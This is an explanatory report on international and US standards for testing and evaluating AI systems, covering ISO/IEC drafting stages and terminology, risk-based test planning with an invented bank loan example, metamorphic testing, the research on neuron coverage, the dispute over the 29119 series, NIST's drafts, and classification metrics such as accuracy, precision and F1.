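# Testing and evaluating AI systems under international standards: what the standards require and what they leave open

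## What the standards are and how they bind

International standards for testing artificial intelligence (AI) systems set out how an organisation plans, carries out and records tests, and in some cases how it calculates the results. A standard is a document that a recognised body has agreed for common use. Following one is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The field is young. The committee that develops most of these standards first met in April 2018, and its overview specification on testing AI systems appeared only in November 2025. The standards cover procedure and measurement in detail but rarely set how well a system has to perform, so developers, customers and regulators mostly decide that themselves.

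### Who writes them

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both in Geneva, publish most of the standards. National bodies such as Britain's BSI and Germany's DIN send the experts and cast the votes. ISO and IEC's joint committee for information technology, JTC 1, includes 47 national bodies and more than 4,500 experts, according to its *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (2025). JTC 1's subcommittee 42 (SC 42) covers AI. According to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, SC 42 had 44 published standards and 48 under development in July 2026.

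SC 42 shares responsibility for testing AI with SC 7, an older subcommittee for software and systems engineering. SC 7 produced the general standard for software testing, the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series, so the two subcommittees run a joint working group on testing AI, with one convener from each. According to the history of SC 42 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024), the committee met in Tokyo in October 2019 and asked its working groups to study how to express requirements and acceptance criteria (the results a test must reach to count as passed) for AI systems as opposed to traditional ones. It also asked for a comparison of how people check the two kinds of system. In April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, it agreed to put a project on the verification and validation of AI systems to a vote. A draft under that title was still out for ballot in September 2026.

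The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC have a parallel committee, JTC 21, which can adopt SC 42's texts or write its own. According to Portail Qualité, its main purpose is to support EU legislation, policies and values. Some of its documents are to become harmonised standards, which carry legal weight under the EU's AI Act. A task group within JTC 21 tries to get a wider range of people to take part. Its *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports on the work of both committees for stakeholders who might join in.

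Other bodies matter less for testing. The IEEE, an engineers' association, publishes the 29119 series jointly with ISO and IEC. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has a standard on AI security, EN 304 223. The security company HackerOne connects it with red teaming and vulnerability disclosure in *Europe's New AI Security Standard*. ITU-T, the standards arm of the United Nations telecommunication agency, has a liaison officer to JTC 1. That officer supplied ITU's *Report of the ISO/IEC JTC 1 Plenary (November 2025)* (2026).

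### Types of document and stages of drafting

An International Standard has the widest agreement behind it. ISO and IEC publish a technical specification (TS) when a full standard would be premature or lack support, and a TS can contain requirements. A technical report (TR) only provides information and contains no requirements to conform to, so a supplier's claim to "comply" with one is meaningless.

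One series can mix these types. The 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks began with a technical report from ISO/IEC (2021). Part 2, from ISO/IEC (2023), is an International Standard, and Part 3 is being developed as one. An International Standard can also replace a technical specification. ISO/IEC (2022) issued TS 4213, on measuring how well machine-learning systems classify data, as a technical specification and now has a draft International Standard that will replace it.

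Each project moves through numbered stages, which ISO shows in its catalogue:

- **Stage 20:** an approved work item (AWI), on which a working group is drafting.
- **Stage 30:** a committee draft (CD), which the committee's own members study.
- **Stage 40:** a draft International Standard (DIS), which goes to the national bodies for a vote called the enquiry.
- **Stage 50:** a final draft (FDIS), for a confirming vote.
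- **Stage 60:** publication.

ISO (2026) sets the approval threshold for both the DIS and FDIS votes at 75% of the member bodies casting a vote. A technical specification has no enquiry stage. Its draft, a DTS, goes to ballot at stage 50, and a ".2" at the end of a draft's number marks a second attempt. The procedural rules have just changed. Rossi (2026) informed committees in *Upcoming publication of a single aligned edition of the ISO/IEC Directives* that a common rulebook for ISO and IEC would replace the separate supplements for ISO, IEC and JTC 1 on 5 October 2026.

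Anyone who cites a clause should say whether it comes from the published edition, a draft or a public preview, because a draft can change before publication. The cover of the December 2025 draft of Part 3 of the robustness series (ISO/IEC, 2025) states that the text is "subject to change without notice" and that nobody may refer to it as an International Standard. Drafts are tempting to quote because some are free, while most published standards are not. ISO/IEC (2025) charges 159 Swiss francs for the 34 pages of TS 42119-2.

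Published standards may also soon be revised. ISO/IEC (2023) published the quality model for AI systems, 25059, in June 2023 and marked it for revision that October. ISO/IEC (2024) published the companion guidance, TS 25058, in January 2024 and is already preparing a second edition. Work on generative AI is at an earlier stage. ISO/IEC registered a project on red teaming, meaning organised attempts to make a system fail or cause harm, in April 2025. A project on systems that turn a text prompt into text followed that September, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8*. Even the amendment that adds generative AI to SC 42's basic vocabulary was still a draft in ISO's 2026 catalogue.

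The table shows the status of the main testing documents, as of ISO's catalogue and its monthly list for August 2026.

| Document | Status | Date |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2:2025 | Published | November 2025 |
| ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3.2 | Redraft; ISO set the ballot to close on 24 September 2026 | Registered 6 February 2026 |
| ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7 | Approved work item | Since 15 April 2025 |
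| ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8 | Approved work item | Since 12 September 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213:2022 | Published, to be replaced | October 2022 |
| ISO/IEC DIS 4213 | Enquiry; ISO set the ballot to close on 20 October 2026 | Registered 29 May 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1:2021 | Published | 2021 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023 | Published | July 2023 |
| ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 | Enquiry closed | 28 April 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 25059:2023 | Published, to be replaced | June 2023 |
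| ISO/IEC DIS 25059 (second edition) | Enquiry closed | March 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 25058:2024 | Published, to be replaced | January 2024 |
| ISO/IEC AWI 25058 (second edition) | Approved work item | Mid-2026 |
| ISO/IEC 5259, Parts 1 to 6 | All published | By mid-2026 |

### "Shall", "should" and "can"

ISO and IEC give certain verbs fixed meanings in their drafting rules. "Shall" marks a requirement, which an organisation must meet to claim conformity. "Should" marks a recommendation, which an organisation can depart from and still conform. "May" gives permission. "Can" states that something is possible, without requiring or recommending it.

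In an invented example, a standard reads "the tester shall record the version of the model", and a test log without the version breaks conformity. Omitting the room temperature does not break conformity if the standard reads "the tester should record the room temperature". The sentence "A test log can help to trace failures" is a statement of fact.

Standards also distinguish normative from informative text. Normative text contains the document's provisions, which include recommendations as well as requirements. Informative text helps the reader understand those provisions, and includes the foreword, the introduction, notes, examples, and any annex labelled "informative". A "should" in the main body is therefore normative but not mandatory, though people often use the two words as if they meant the same thing.

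These standards bind only those who have a reason to conform. A hospital can write TS 42119-2 into a purchase contract, which makes each "shall" in it an obligation on the supplier. A legislator can refer to a standard in a law. CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 25059:2024* (2024) adopted the international text of the AI quality model as a European standard without modification. The standards organisations of 34 countries must therefore adopt it as a national standard, but this does not oblige companies in those countries to use it.

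### Process, method and result

A "shall" can be strict and still leave the important decision open. "The tester shall define acceptance criteria before the test" (again an invented example) is binding, but a tester who writes down a pass mark of 60% has met it. How much a requirement settles depends on whether it fixes a process to follow, a method of measurement or a result to reach.

TS 42119-2 is mainly about process, since ISO/IEC describes it as requirements and guidance on applying the 29119 series to AI systems. The draft of 4213 specifies methods. ISO/IEC says it covers methodologies for measuring the performance of AI models on tasks such as classification. To find a standard that sets required results, one has to look outside AI. For example, ISO's August 2026 list includes a draft on night-vision equipment for high-speed craft, with "methods of testing and required test results"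 in its title.

Two suppliers may both conform to a process standard and still report figures that can't be compared, because one measures the share of correct answers and the other the share of dangerous errors. If the standard sets a common method, their figures are comparable, but one supplier may release its system at 80% while the other waits until its system reaches 99%. Only a standard that also sets a required result could rule one of them out.

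The scope statements for the 42119, 4213, 24029 and 25059 documents list processes, methodologies, quality models and guidance, but no required results. For example, ISO/IEC says an organisation can check whether its quality requirements are complete by comparing them with the quality model's list of characteristics. The comparison can show that the organisation forgot to set a requirement for robustness, but the organisation still has to choose the level. This is reasonable, because one error rate would hardly suit both a film recommender and a tumour detector. However, a reader who learns that a system was "tested in accordance with the standard" knows little about its quality without also knowing the pass mark.

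### Why learning systems are hard to test

Ordinary software testing relies on a written specification. Suppose a program charges one price for parcels up to 100 grams and a higher price above that. The tester tries 99, 100 and 101 grams, and knows from the rule what each price should be. If the program gives a wrong price, a programmer can find the faulty line and correct it.

A learning system gets its behaviour from data. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs fit the examples, and no line of code contains the rule for telling a cat from a dog. Because a fault may lie in the examples, the thing under test, which the standards call the test item, can be a dataset as well as a model or a whole system. Testers of ordinary software often check what share of the code their tests have run, but this measure loses its value for a typical neural network, where almost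 any single input runs nearly all the code. Repairs are also harder to contain than in ordinary software, because retraining a model to fix one error can unintentionally change its answers to other inputs.

Often the correct output is also not specified. Many summaries of the same article are acceptable, and no document lists them. Even where one right answer exists, as with a tumour in a scan, the tester depends on labels from people who sometimes disagree or make mistakes.

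Outputs can also vary between runs. Many text generators pick each next word partly at random. A system that answers a question correctly nine times out of ten will usually pass a single trial, but its chance of passing five in a row is only about 59% (0.9⁵). ISO/IEC cites this variation, along with behaviour that can change over time, as a reason traditional quality models do not fully fit AI.

The number of possible inputs is another difficulty. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 values, each with 256 possible levels, so there are 256 to the power of 150,528 different images, a number more than 362,000 digits long. Ordinary programs can also have enormous input spaces, but their testers can use the written rule to group inputs that the program should treat alike, such as all parcels under 100 grams. A neural network may give different answers for two images that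 look the same to a person, so a correct answer on one does not guarantee a correct answer on the other.

For these reasons, a test of a learning system mostly yields an estimate. If a model gets 970 of 1,000 images right, its accuracy is probably near 97% on images of the same kind. SC 42 has built this into its vocabulary. As arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059* explains, the AI quality model changes the usual definition of functional correctness because AI systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances". Testers therefore have to ask how many wrong outputs are tolerable, and of which kind, rather than count each one as a defect to remove, as they would in ordinary software.

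### Training, validation and test data

Such an estimate is fair only if the test questions are new to the system. Developers therefore split their data into training data to fit the model, validation data to compare candidate models and adjust their settings, and test data to assess the final model. The test data has to stay separate from the other two sets.

Validation data cannot also do the last job, even though the model did not learn from it directly, because the team uses it to choose between versions of the model. Suppose a team trains twenty versions, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and scores them all on 1,500 validation images. By chance, some will score a little above 90% and some a little below. If their errors are independent, the best of the twenty will score about 91.4% on average. The team will pick that version, but its extra 1.4 points are due to chance and will disappear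 on fresh data.

"Validation" also has an older meaning in engineering, where it is paired with "verification". Verification confirms that a system meets its specified requirements, and validation confirms that it meets the needs of a specific intended use. Both require objective evidence. A system that reads medical scans passes verification on accuracy if it reaches the 90% in its specification. Validation checks whether it is useful in a particular clinic, with older scanners and different patients.

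The draft of 42119-3, which ISO/IEC describes as covering the verification and validation analysis of AI systems, uses "validation" in the engineering sense of checking that a system suits its intended use. Machine-learning engineers usually use the word for choosing a model's settings before the final test. When they report that they have "validated" a model, they may have done only that, which is no evidence that the system suits its intended use.

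## Planning the tests from the risks

The technical specification TS 42119-2, part of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025), adapts the general software-testing standards in the 29119 series to AI systems. An organisation that follows it first works out what could go wrong with its system and then chooses tests to match. The specification's public preview, which runs from the scope to the start of the list of test types in clause 7.3.2, contains three central requirements:

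- Clause 5.1: the organisation shall test AI systems and their components in accordance with ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-2, on test processes.
- Clause 5.6: it shall document that testing in accordance with ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-3, on test documentation.
- Clause 7.1: where software testing can address a risk at least in part, it shall determine appropriate means of treating that risk.

Part 2 of the 29119 series describes test processes at three levels. At the organisational level, a company sets policy for all its projects. At the management level, someone plans, monitors and closes the testing of one project. At the dynamic level, testers design test cases, prepare an environment, run the tests and report the results. Part 3 specifies the documents this work produces, such as test plans, status reports and incident reports. TS 42119-2 lists only these two parts as normative references. For guidance,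 it also draws on Part 4, which covers test design techniques, and ISO/IEC 20246, which covers reviews.

An organisation can meet the requirement in clause 7.1 for a given risk without testing for it, provided that it can defend its choice of treatment as appropriate. ISO/IEC lists accepting the risk, transferring it to someone else and preparing a contingency plan as alternatives that sometimes work better than testing.

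### Rating the risks

Consider a bank that wants a machine-learning model to approve or reject personal loans (the bank and all its figures are invented). Its first job is to list the risks. Clause 6 suggests several ways to find them, including checklists based on the quality model for AI systems, 25059. It also divides an AI system into areas where risks can arise: the development process, the AI functions such as decisions, the model, the data, the inputs and the outputs. Going through these areas, the bank finds three risks:

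- The training data contains few self-employed applicants.
- The model rejects creditworthy applicants under 25 more often than older ones.
- The web form sends monthly income to a model that expects annual income.

Clause 5.7 recommends, but does not require, that the organisation identify the relevant stakeholders, document them and use the same group throughout. The recommendation matters here because a data team working alone might never think of the self-employed.

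Next, the bank rates each risk. TS 42119-2 defines risk as the combination of a negative event's probability and severity. Evidence on likelihood can come from the quality of the requirements, the abilities of the staff, the complexity of the system and past projects. Likelihood and consequences together give each risk a level of exposure, which determines its priority. The preview contains no scale or formula for this.

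The bank scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. The age bias gets 3 × 5 = 15, the gap in the data 4 × 3 = 12 and the income error 2 × 5 = 10. If the bank added the scores instead, the age bias would still come first with 8, but the other two risks would tie at 7. The ranking also depends on judgement. If a tester scored the income error's likelihood as 3 instead of 2, it would tie with the age bias at 15.

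Ratings can change as the bank acts on them because, as ISO/IEC warns, treating one risk can cause or increase another. For example, buying extra records on self-employed people from a data broker would fill the gap in the data but might introduce wrong labels. Testing cannot address some risks, such as a shortage of trained designers.

### Choosing levels, types and techniques

A test level is a stage of testing with its own objectives and usually its own kind of test item. The common levels are unit testing, which checks pieces of code; integration testing, which checks whether components work together; system testing, which checks the whole system; and acceptance testing, which checks whether the system is acceptable to its users.

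TS 42119-2 adds two test levels for AI, which typically come after unit testing and before integration testing. Data quality testing examines the data used to produce the model, and model testing checks whether the model performs acceptably in its intended context. Data quality testing usually comes first, because poor data tends to yield a poor model, but teams can go back and forth between the two. If a system contains several models, each one goes through both levels. ISO/IEC also calls for repeating the model tests periodically once the system is in use.

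A test type concerns a quality characteristic, such as security or usability, and can be used at more than one level. The bank could measure response time on the model alone and again on the complete system. Some types involve static testing, in which testers examine an item without running it, as when they review the training data. Feeding applications to the model and checking its decisions is dynamic testing.

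The bank's plan now looks like this:

| Risk | Likelihood × severity | Test level | Test type | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model rejects creditworthy under-25s more often | 3 × 5 = 15 | Model testing | Bias | Model version, sample, error rate for each age group |
| Few self-employed applicants in the training data | 4 × 3 = 12 | Data quality testing | Data representativeness | Dataset version, share of self-employed people in the data and among real applicants |
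| Form sends monthly income instead of annual | 2 × 5 = 10 | Integration testing | Functional | Test cases, expected and actual values, incident report for each failure |

A tester uses a test design technique to turn a row of this table into test cases. A common one is equivalence partitioning, which groups the inputs, as in the parcel price example. If the bank lends between 1,000 and 50,000 euros, the amounts fall into three groups: too low, allowed and too high. Boundary value analysis adds cases at the edges, such as 999, 1,000, 50,000 and 50,001 euros.

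A coverage measure is the share of such items that the tests have exercised. Tests with 500 and 20,000 euros cover two of the three groups, or 67%. This figure is useful for the web form, because a programmer wrote a rule for each group, but much less useful for the model, which has no such rules.

To test the model, the bank needs a large enough sample. Suppose the model wrongly rejects 10% of creditworthy applicants in both age groups, so it has no real bias, and the bank will tolerate a measured gap of up to 3 percentage points. With 100 creditworthy applicants from each group, this fair model would fail by chance about four times in ten. With 2,500 from each group, it would almost never fail. The preview contains no minimum sample size, so a test of either size could appear in a plan that follows the specification.

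The bank also has to decide when to stop testing, and should do so before it sees any results. A flawed model with a 20% chance of passing any single test has a 67% chance of passing at least one of five tests on fresh samples (1 − 0.8⁵). If the bank keeps testing until the model passes and files only the last report, that report will be accurate but misleading, because it omits the earlier failures.

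The next table separates what the ISO/IEC texts settle from what remains for the bank.

| Step | What the standards settle | What the bank decides |
|---|---|---|
| Find the risks | Suggested sources and areas to search | Which risks go on the list |
| Rate them | Exposure combines likelihood and consequences | The scale, the formula and each score |
| Treat them | The bank must determine appropriate means | Whether to test, accept or transfer each risk |
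| Select tests | Names and usual order of the levels; a choice of types and techniques | Which of them to use |
| Run the tests | The process, through 29119-2 | Sample size, acceptance criterion and when to stop |
| Keep records | The documents and their contents, through 29119-3 | How far to explain its choices |

### Testing without an answer key

The plan for testing age bias assumes that the bank knows which applicants are creditworthy. The bank can find this out only for people it lent money to, and only after they have had time to repay. It could use its loan officers' past decisions as the correct answers, but then the test would score a model as correct when it repeated their mistakes.

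Testers call an independent source of the correct answer an "oracle". Elaine Weyuker's *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982) describes programs that have no oracle, or whose oracle is too difficult to use in practice. Many learning systems are of this kind.

Metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen and colleagues introduced in 1998, can reveal some faults even when nobody knows the correct output. The tester changes the input in a known way and checks whether the output changes as it should. Suppose the model gives an applicant with an income of 30,000 euros a 72% chance of repaying. The tester raises the income to 35,000 euros and changes nothing else. If the estimate falls to 68%, something is probably wrong, even though nobody knows this applicant's true chance of repaying.

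Other relations suit other risks. An applicant should get the same score whether the form collects a monthly income of 2,500 euros or an annual income of 30,000, so different scores would reveal the bank's income error. The order in which applications arrive should not affect the scores either.

*DeepTest* (Yuchi Tian and colleagues, 2018) used this approach to find thousands of erroneous behaviours in three driving models that had performed well in a public self-driving competition. The researchers added rain, fog or blur to road images and checked whether the models still chose roughly the same steering angle. They had to allow some tolerance, because a small change in steering can be harmless.

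A model that approves everybody satisfies all the relations above, so passing the tests is no evidence of accuracy. A relation may also be wrong. For example, a sudden large rise in declared income can be a sign of fraud, in which case a lower score would be sensible. Metamorphic tests are therefore good at exposing faults, but they cannot replace measuring accuracy against reliable labels where the bank has them.

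### Whether neuron coverage finds faults

Testers also need to know whether they have tested enough. Code coverage is of little use for neural networks, so Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as a substitute in *DeepXplore* (2017). A neural network consists of many small computing units, called neurons, that each output a number. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. If a set of tests pushes 700 of a network's 1,000 neurons above the threshold, its neuron coverage is 70%.

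*DeepXplore* searched for inputs that both activated new neurons and made several networks trained for the same task disagree. A disagreement means that at least one network is wrong, so the method can detect errors without an oracle. It found thousands of errors in image classifiers, driving models and other networks, and many researchers later developed finer versions of the coverage measure.

The design left open whether coverage had helped to find the errors or whether the search for disagreement alone had found them. Zenan Li and colleagues (2019) argued in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* that the apparent success was more likely due to the search for inputs that fool a network. Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) then tested the measure directly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They generated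 test sets with higher and lower coverage and compared them. The sets with higher coverage tended to detect fewer defects, contain inputs that were less natural and produce a more lopsided range of predictions.

In *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization and Active Learning*, Michael Weiss and Paolo Tonella (2022) used 32,200 trained models to compare ways of choosing which inputs to test first. Simpler measures, based on how uncertain the model was about its own answer, outperformed neuron coverage. This fits how networks work, since a neuron usually contributes to many decisions, and knowing it was once active reveals little about whether any of them was right.

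Neuron coverage entered the standards while this research was still in progress. ISO/IEC's technical report TR 29119-11 (2020), an earlier guide to testing AI-based systems, described it together with related measures. TS 42119-2 has a clause on "specialist test coverage measures". An organisation choosing among such measures should ask for evidence that a higher score means more faults found. For neuron coverage, the evidence suggests that it does not.

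### The dispute over the 29119 series

The first two requirements of TS 42119-2 are based on the 29119 series, which many testers rejected when it was new. ISO, IEC and IEEE published the first three parts in 2013. In August 2014 James Christie, a testing consultant and former auditor, criticised them at a testers' conference in New York. The International Society for Software Testing then launched a petition, Stop 29119, asking ISO to withdraw the published parts and stop work on the rest.

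The petitioners said that the series lacked consensus, which ISO defines as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of those concerned. They argued that professional testers were an important part and were plainly opposed. Critics also said that the series rewards paperwork. Auditors and customers can check whether a test plan exists far more easily than they can judge whether a tester had good ideas, so a team under pressure to conform will put its effort into the plan. Some added that consultants and certification businesses stood to profit.

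Stuart Reid, who led the working group behind the series, replied that using the standards was voluntary and that the group's experts came from many countries. National bodies could comment on the drafts. He also rejected the charge about paperwork, saying the standards suit agile projects and exploratory testing, in which testers design tests as they go. Part 2 allows "tailored conformance", so an organisation can leave out processes it does not need if it gives reasons.

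Reid answered the claim that the series forces every team to write long documents well, but his reply is weaker on the point about incentives. In the loan example, the bank could write a complete plan, log and report for a bias test with 100 applicants per group, and the documents would look the same as those for a test with 2,500. Only a reader who understood the statistics would notice that the smaller test was almost worthless, though even that reader would need the documents to notice it. Both sides argued mainly from professional experience, and neither produced a controlled comparison of how many defects teams find with and without the series.

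### Two American proposals

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on two texts that approach planning differently. On 29 July 2025 it released the outline of a "zero draft", a preliminary text for a standards committee to take up. *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) covers testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). NIST intends to send the finished draft to the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If SC 42 adopts the project, NIST will have no more influence over the result than any other contributor.

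The proposed standard would be a framework for choosing methods. NIST considers the methods themselves too unsettled to standardise and puts them in an appendix. The outline also uses "testing" more narrowly than ISO/IEC does. In TS 42119-2, testing is any set of activities that helps to discover or evaluate the properties of a test item. In the outline, it is one of several forms of evaluation and must measure something by a strictly specified, repeatable procedure. The bank's review of its training data would therefore be static testing under TS 42119-2, but if the review were informal, it would only be evaluation under NIST's definition.

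NIST acknowledges that some objectives, including disputed ethical ones, may never be fully testable. Evaluators often cannot establish that an AI system is trustworthy by testing its parts separately, because the parts interact in ways that are hard to predict. This complicates the sequence of levels in TS 42119-2, though NIST concludes that such methods often need adapting and does not reject them. NIST also wants reports to explain what the evaluators could not measure, how uncertain the results are and why they made their choices. A report on the bank's 100-applicant test that met these expectations would reveal the test's weakness, which partly answers the critics of 29119.

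Most public comments supported the project but asked for more content. TechNet's *Comment on NIST Zero Draft for AI TEVV* (2025), from a network of technology executives, welcomed the lack of prescribed methods but proposed a library of standard metrics and a common severity scale, modelled on the one security specialists use for software flaws. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) also asked for a severity scale, and both groups wanted red teaming moved from the appendix into the main text. With a common scale, the bank in the loan example would no longer choose its own severity scale, and its score of 5 would mean the same as another bank's, which it currently does not.

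Other commenters doubted that one framework could fit every system. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a non-profit that AI companies support, contrasted a model that detects pneumonia in X-rays with a general-purpose model. Developers of the X-ray model know its inputs, outputs and risks fairly well in advance. Developers of a general-purpose model cannot list them all, so the forum asked for separate guidance. It also wanted evaluators to consider marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. The difficulty of listing risks also matters for TS 42119-2, because a plan built from a list of risks is limited by the quality of that list.

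Commenters also criticized the outline's vocabulary and scope. The American College of Radiology's *Comments to NIST on Proposed AI Standard* (2025) noted that the outline did not reconcile its terms with ISO/IEC's AI vocabulary, and said it covered too little about monitoring after release. Hugging Face's *Response to NIST AI Standards "Zero Drafts" TEVV RFI* (2025), from a company that hosts AI models, asked for guidance on whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. The Leadership Conference's *Comments on Proposed Zero Draft Outline for a Standard on AI* (2025), from a civil rights coalition, called for mechanisms to address and avoid harm.

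Progress has been slow. At the end of July 2026, NIST still listed the testing text as an outline, although it had just published a full draft of a companion text on documentation. NIST has assigned the testing text to a task group in its AI consortium, whose activities were due to resume in August.

That month NIST also released a separate draft, NIST AI 200-2. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes how to build an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. The name comes from sports such as the decathlon. A system goes through "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to what the organisation wants to measure. NIST took comments on the draft until 6 October 2026.

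Larry Marks, a consultant on governance and risk, welcomed the draft. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, gives its four stages as follows:

1. Articulate and organize: the organisation states its objectives and arranges the evaluation around them.
2. Define and construct: it decides what to measure and how.
3. Apply and measure: it runs the assessment.
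4. Synthesize and interrogate: it interprets the results to support a decision.

For the loan model, the bank might begin with the aim of lending to more self-employed people without increasing defaults. It could then run the model on last year's applications and have loan officers try it on new ones. In the last stage, it would ask whether the results justify using the model for self-employed applicants or only for salaried ones.

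TS 42119-2 would take the same bank through much of the same work, but starting from objectives instead of risks. Because risks describe failures, a team could treat every risk on its list without learning whether the model is worth having. Starting from objectives makes that question hard to avoid, but the team may miss a harm that nobody at the bank had an objective to prevent, such as the bias against young applicants. Neither approach prevents an organisation from listing both risks and objectives, so the two can complement each other.

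The TEVV-Athlon draft also warns about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people treat it as a target. Marks applies this to compliance departments, which he says can become very good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. For any evaluation, he would ask what the organisation wanted to learn, why it chose those measurements, what limited the results and what it did not test. The bank could answer all four questions in a page of its test report, whichever framework it used.

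## Measuring accuracy and bias, and choosing the pass mark

ISO/IEC standards help organisations a great deal with scoring an AI system, but much less with deciding what score is good enough. The main standard for classification (sorting items into classes such as "tumour" and "no tumour") is TS 4213, ISO/IEC's *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022). India has adopted the text without deviations, and the clauses cited here follow the proof of the Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Assessment of Machine Learning Classification Performance* (2023).

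### Keeping the test fair

A model can score well because of a flaw in the test. Clause 5.3 of TS 4213 sets out controls against such flaws, but only some of them are requirements:

- The test data shall not overlap with the training data.
- All models in a comparison shall face the same test data.
- Nobody shall use information from the test set to adjust a model's settings.
- The hardware and system software shall stay the same throughout the assessment.

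Most of the remaining provisions are recommendations. For example, test data "should be representative of the intended use of the system". A hospital whose patients are mostly over 60 could therefore test a model on scans of 30-year-olds and still claim conformity, although clause 7.1 would require it to account for the number and distribution of its samples.

Separating training data from test data takes more than deleting duplicates. TS 4213 gives the example of a model that tells native from non-native Spanish speakers, using several recordings of each person. If one person's recordings are in both sets, the model can recognise the voice and repeat the answer it learned in training. Its test score will be too high, because in real use the speakers will be new to it. This is information leakage, and the remedy is to keep all of a person's recordings in the same set. The same problem arises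 when a hospital has several scans of each patient.

A channel effect is a pattern in the data that comes from how it was collected. If all the cat pictures in a dataset are sharp and all the dog pictures are blurred, a model can learn to tell sharp from blurred instead of cats from dogs. If most tumour scans come from a cancer centre and most healthy ones from a general clinic, a model may learn to recognise the scanner. Splitting the data by patient does not help, since the same pattern appears in both the training and test sets. TS 4213 suggests balancing the sources within each class. Testing on scans from a third hospital would also help expose the problem.

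The test also needs ground truth, the labels that count as correct. When several people label the same items, TS 4213 suggests measuring their agreement with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Suppose two radiologists each report a tumour in 10% of scans and agree on 93% of all scans. Two people who each flagged 10% of scans at random would agree on 82% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Kappa is the share of the remaining 18 percentage points that the radiologists achieved, (93 − 82) / 18, or about 0.61. TS 4213 sets no minimum level of agreement.

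Where data is scarce, developers often use cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, five parts, train a model on four and test it on the fifth, then repeat until each part has served once as the test set. This makes good use of the data, but the average score comes from five models that will not be deployed. Developers usually then train a final model on all the data, and according to clause 5.3.6, the average only roughly approximates that model's performance. The same clause advises against comparing one model's cross-validation score with another model's score from a single split.

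### Choosing what to measure

The organisation has to know which property matters before it calculates anything. The quality model in 25059 lists the candidates. The one closest to accuracy is functional correctness, the degree to which a system provides correct results with the needed precision. More of a property is not always better. CEN's *Quality models for AI systems* (2025), the draft second edition, points out that a system that adapts readily to new data can also become more likely to repeat unhelpful choices.

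TS 25058 connects these properties to tests. Its final draft, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for quality evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) systems* (2023), says the choice of measure should depend on the type of problem and the stakeholders' goals. It refers to TS 4213 for classification and lists other ways to check correctness, such as a panel of experts, a comparison with the system being replaced and a field trial. Its introduction states that it gives no exact measurements or thresholds because they vary with the system. The planned second edition, ISO/IEC's *Measurement and guidance for quality evaluation of AI systems*, will contain a set of quality measures, but its scope statement does not mention thresholds.

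The 5259 series plays a similar role for data. Part 2 contains measures of data quality, and Part 4 describes a process for using them. Part 1 defines data quality as meeting the organisation's own data requirements in a given context, so a dataset's quality depends on its purpose. For example, ten thousand adult chest scans may be excellent data for a model that reads adult scans but useless for one that reads children's.

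A hospital using these documents together might first pick functional correctness from the quality model, then decide with its doctors that missed tumours matter most. It could then find the formula for counting them in TS 4213 and use the 5259 measures to check that its test scans can support the result.

### Five measures from one table

Suppose the hospital's model processes 1,000 scans, 100 of which show a tumour. TS 4213 derives most of its measures from a confusion matrix, which sorts the results by the model's output and the correct answer.

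| | Tumour present | No tumour |
|---|---|---|
| **Model reports a tumour** | 80 true positives | 30 false positives |
| **Model reports none** | 20 false negatives | 870 true negatives |

The same four numbers give very different scores:

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all scans classified correctly | (80 + 870) / 1,000 | 95.0% |
| Sensitivity, or recall | Share of tumours the model found | 80 / 100 | 80.0% |
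| Specificity | Share of healthy scans it cleared | 870 / 900 | 96.7% |
| Precision | Share of its alarms that were right | 80 / 110 | 72.7% |
| F1 score | Harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity | 160 / (160 + 30 + 20) | 76.2% |

A program that always answered "no tumour" would reach 90% accuracy without analysing a scan, only five points below the 95% that a supplier would naturally advertise. TS 4213 therefore recommends against using accuracy to compare models unless the classes are reasonably balanced, and describes trivial baselines like this one as useful for interpreting a score.

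Accuracy can easily mislead, as an example in the specification shows. In Annex A of the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, a classifier sorts 4,964 samples into three classes and gets 85.92% right. Class B accounts for 4,305 of the samples, so a program that always answered "B" would do better, getting 86.7% right. The classifier finds only 29% of the samples in the small class C, and only 15% of its "C" answers are correct.

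The choice of average can hide or reveal poor performance on small classes. The annex gives a weighted F1 score of 87.6%, in which larger classes count for more, and a macro-average of 63.9%, in which all three classes count equally. An organisation may use either, but clause 6.4.3 requires it to report its basis for choosing.

The F1 score gives precision and sensitivity equal weight, which rarely matches the relative harm of false positives and false negatives. A variant called Fβ has an adjustable weight, β. With β = 2, which favours sensitivity, the hospital's model scores 78.4%. F1 and Fβ leave out the 870 true negatives, so they don't measure how well the model identifies healthy patients.

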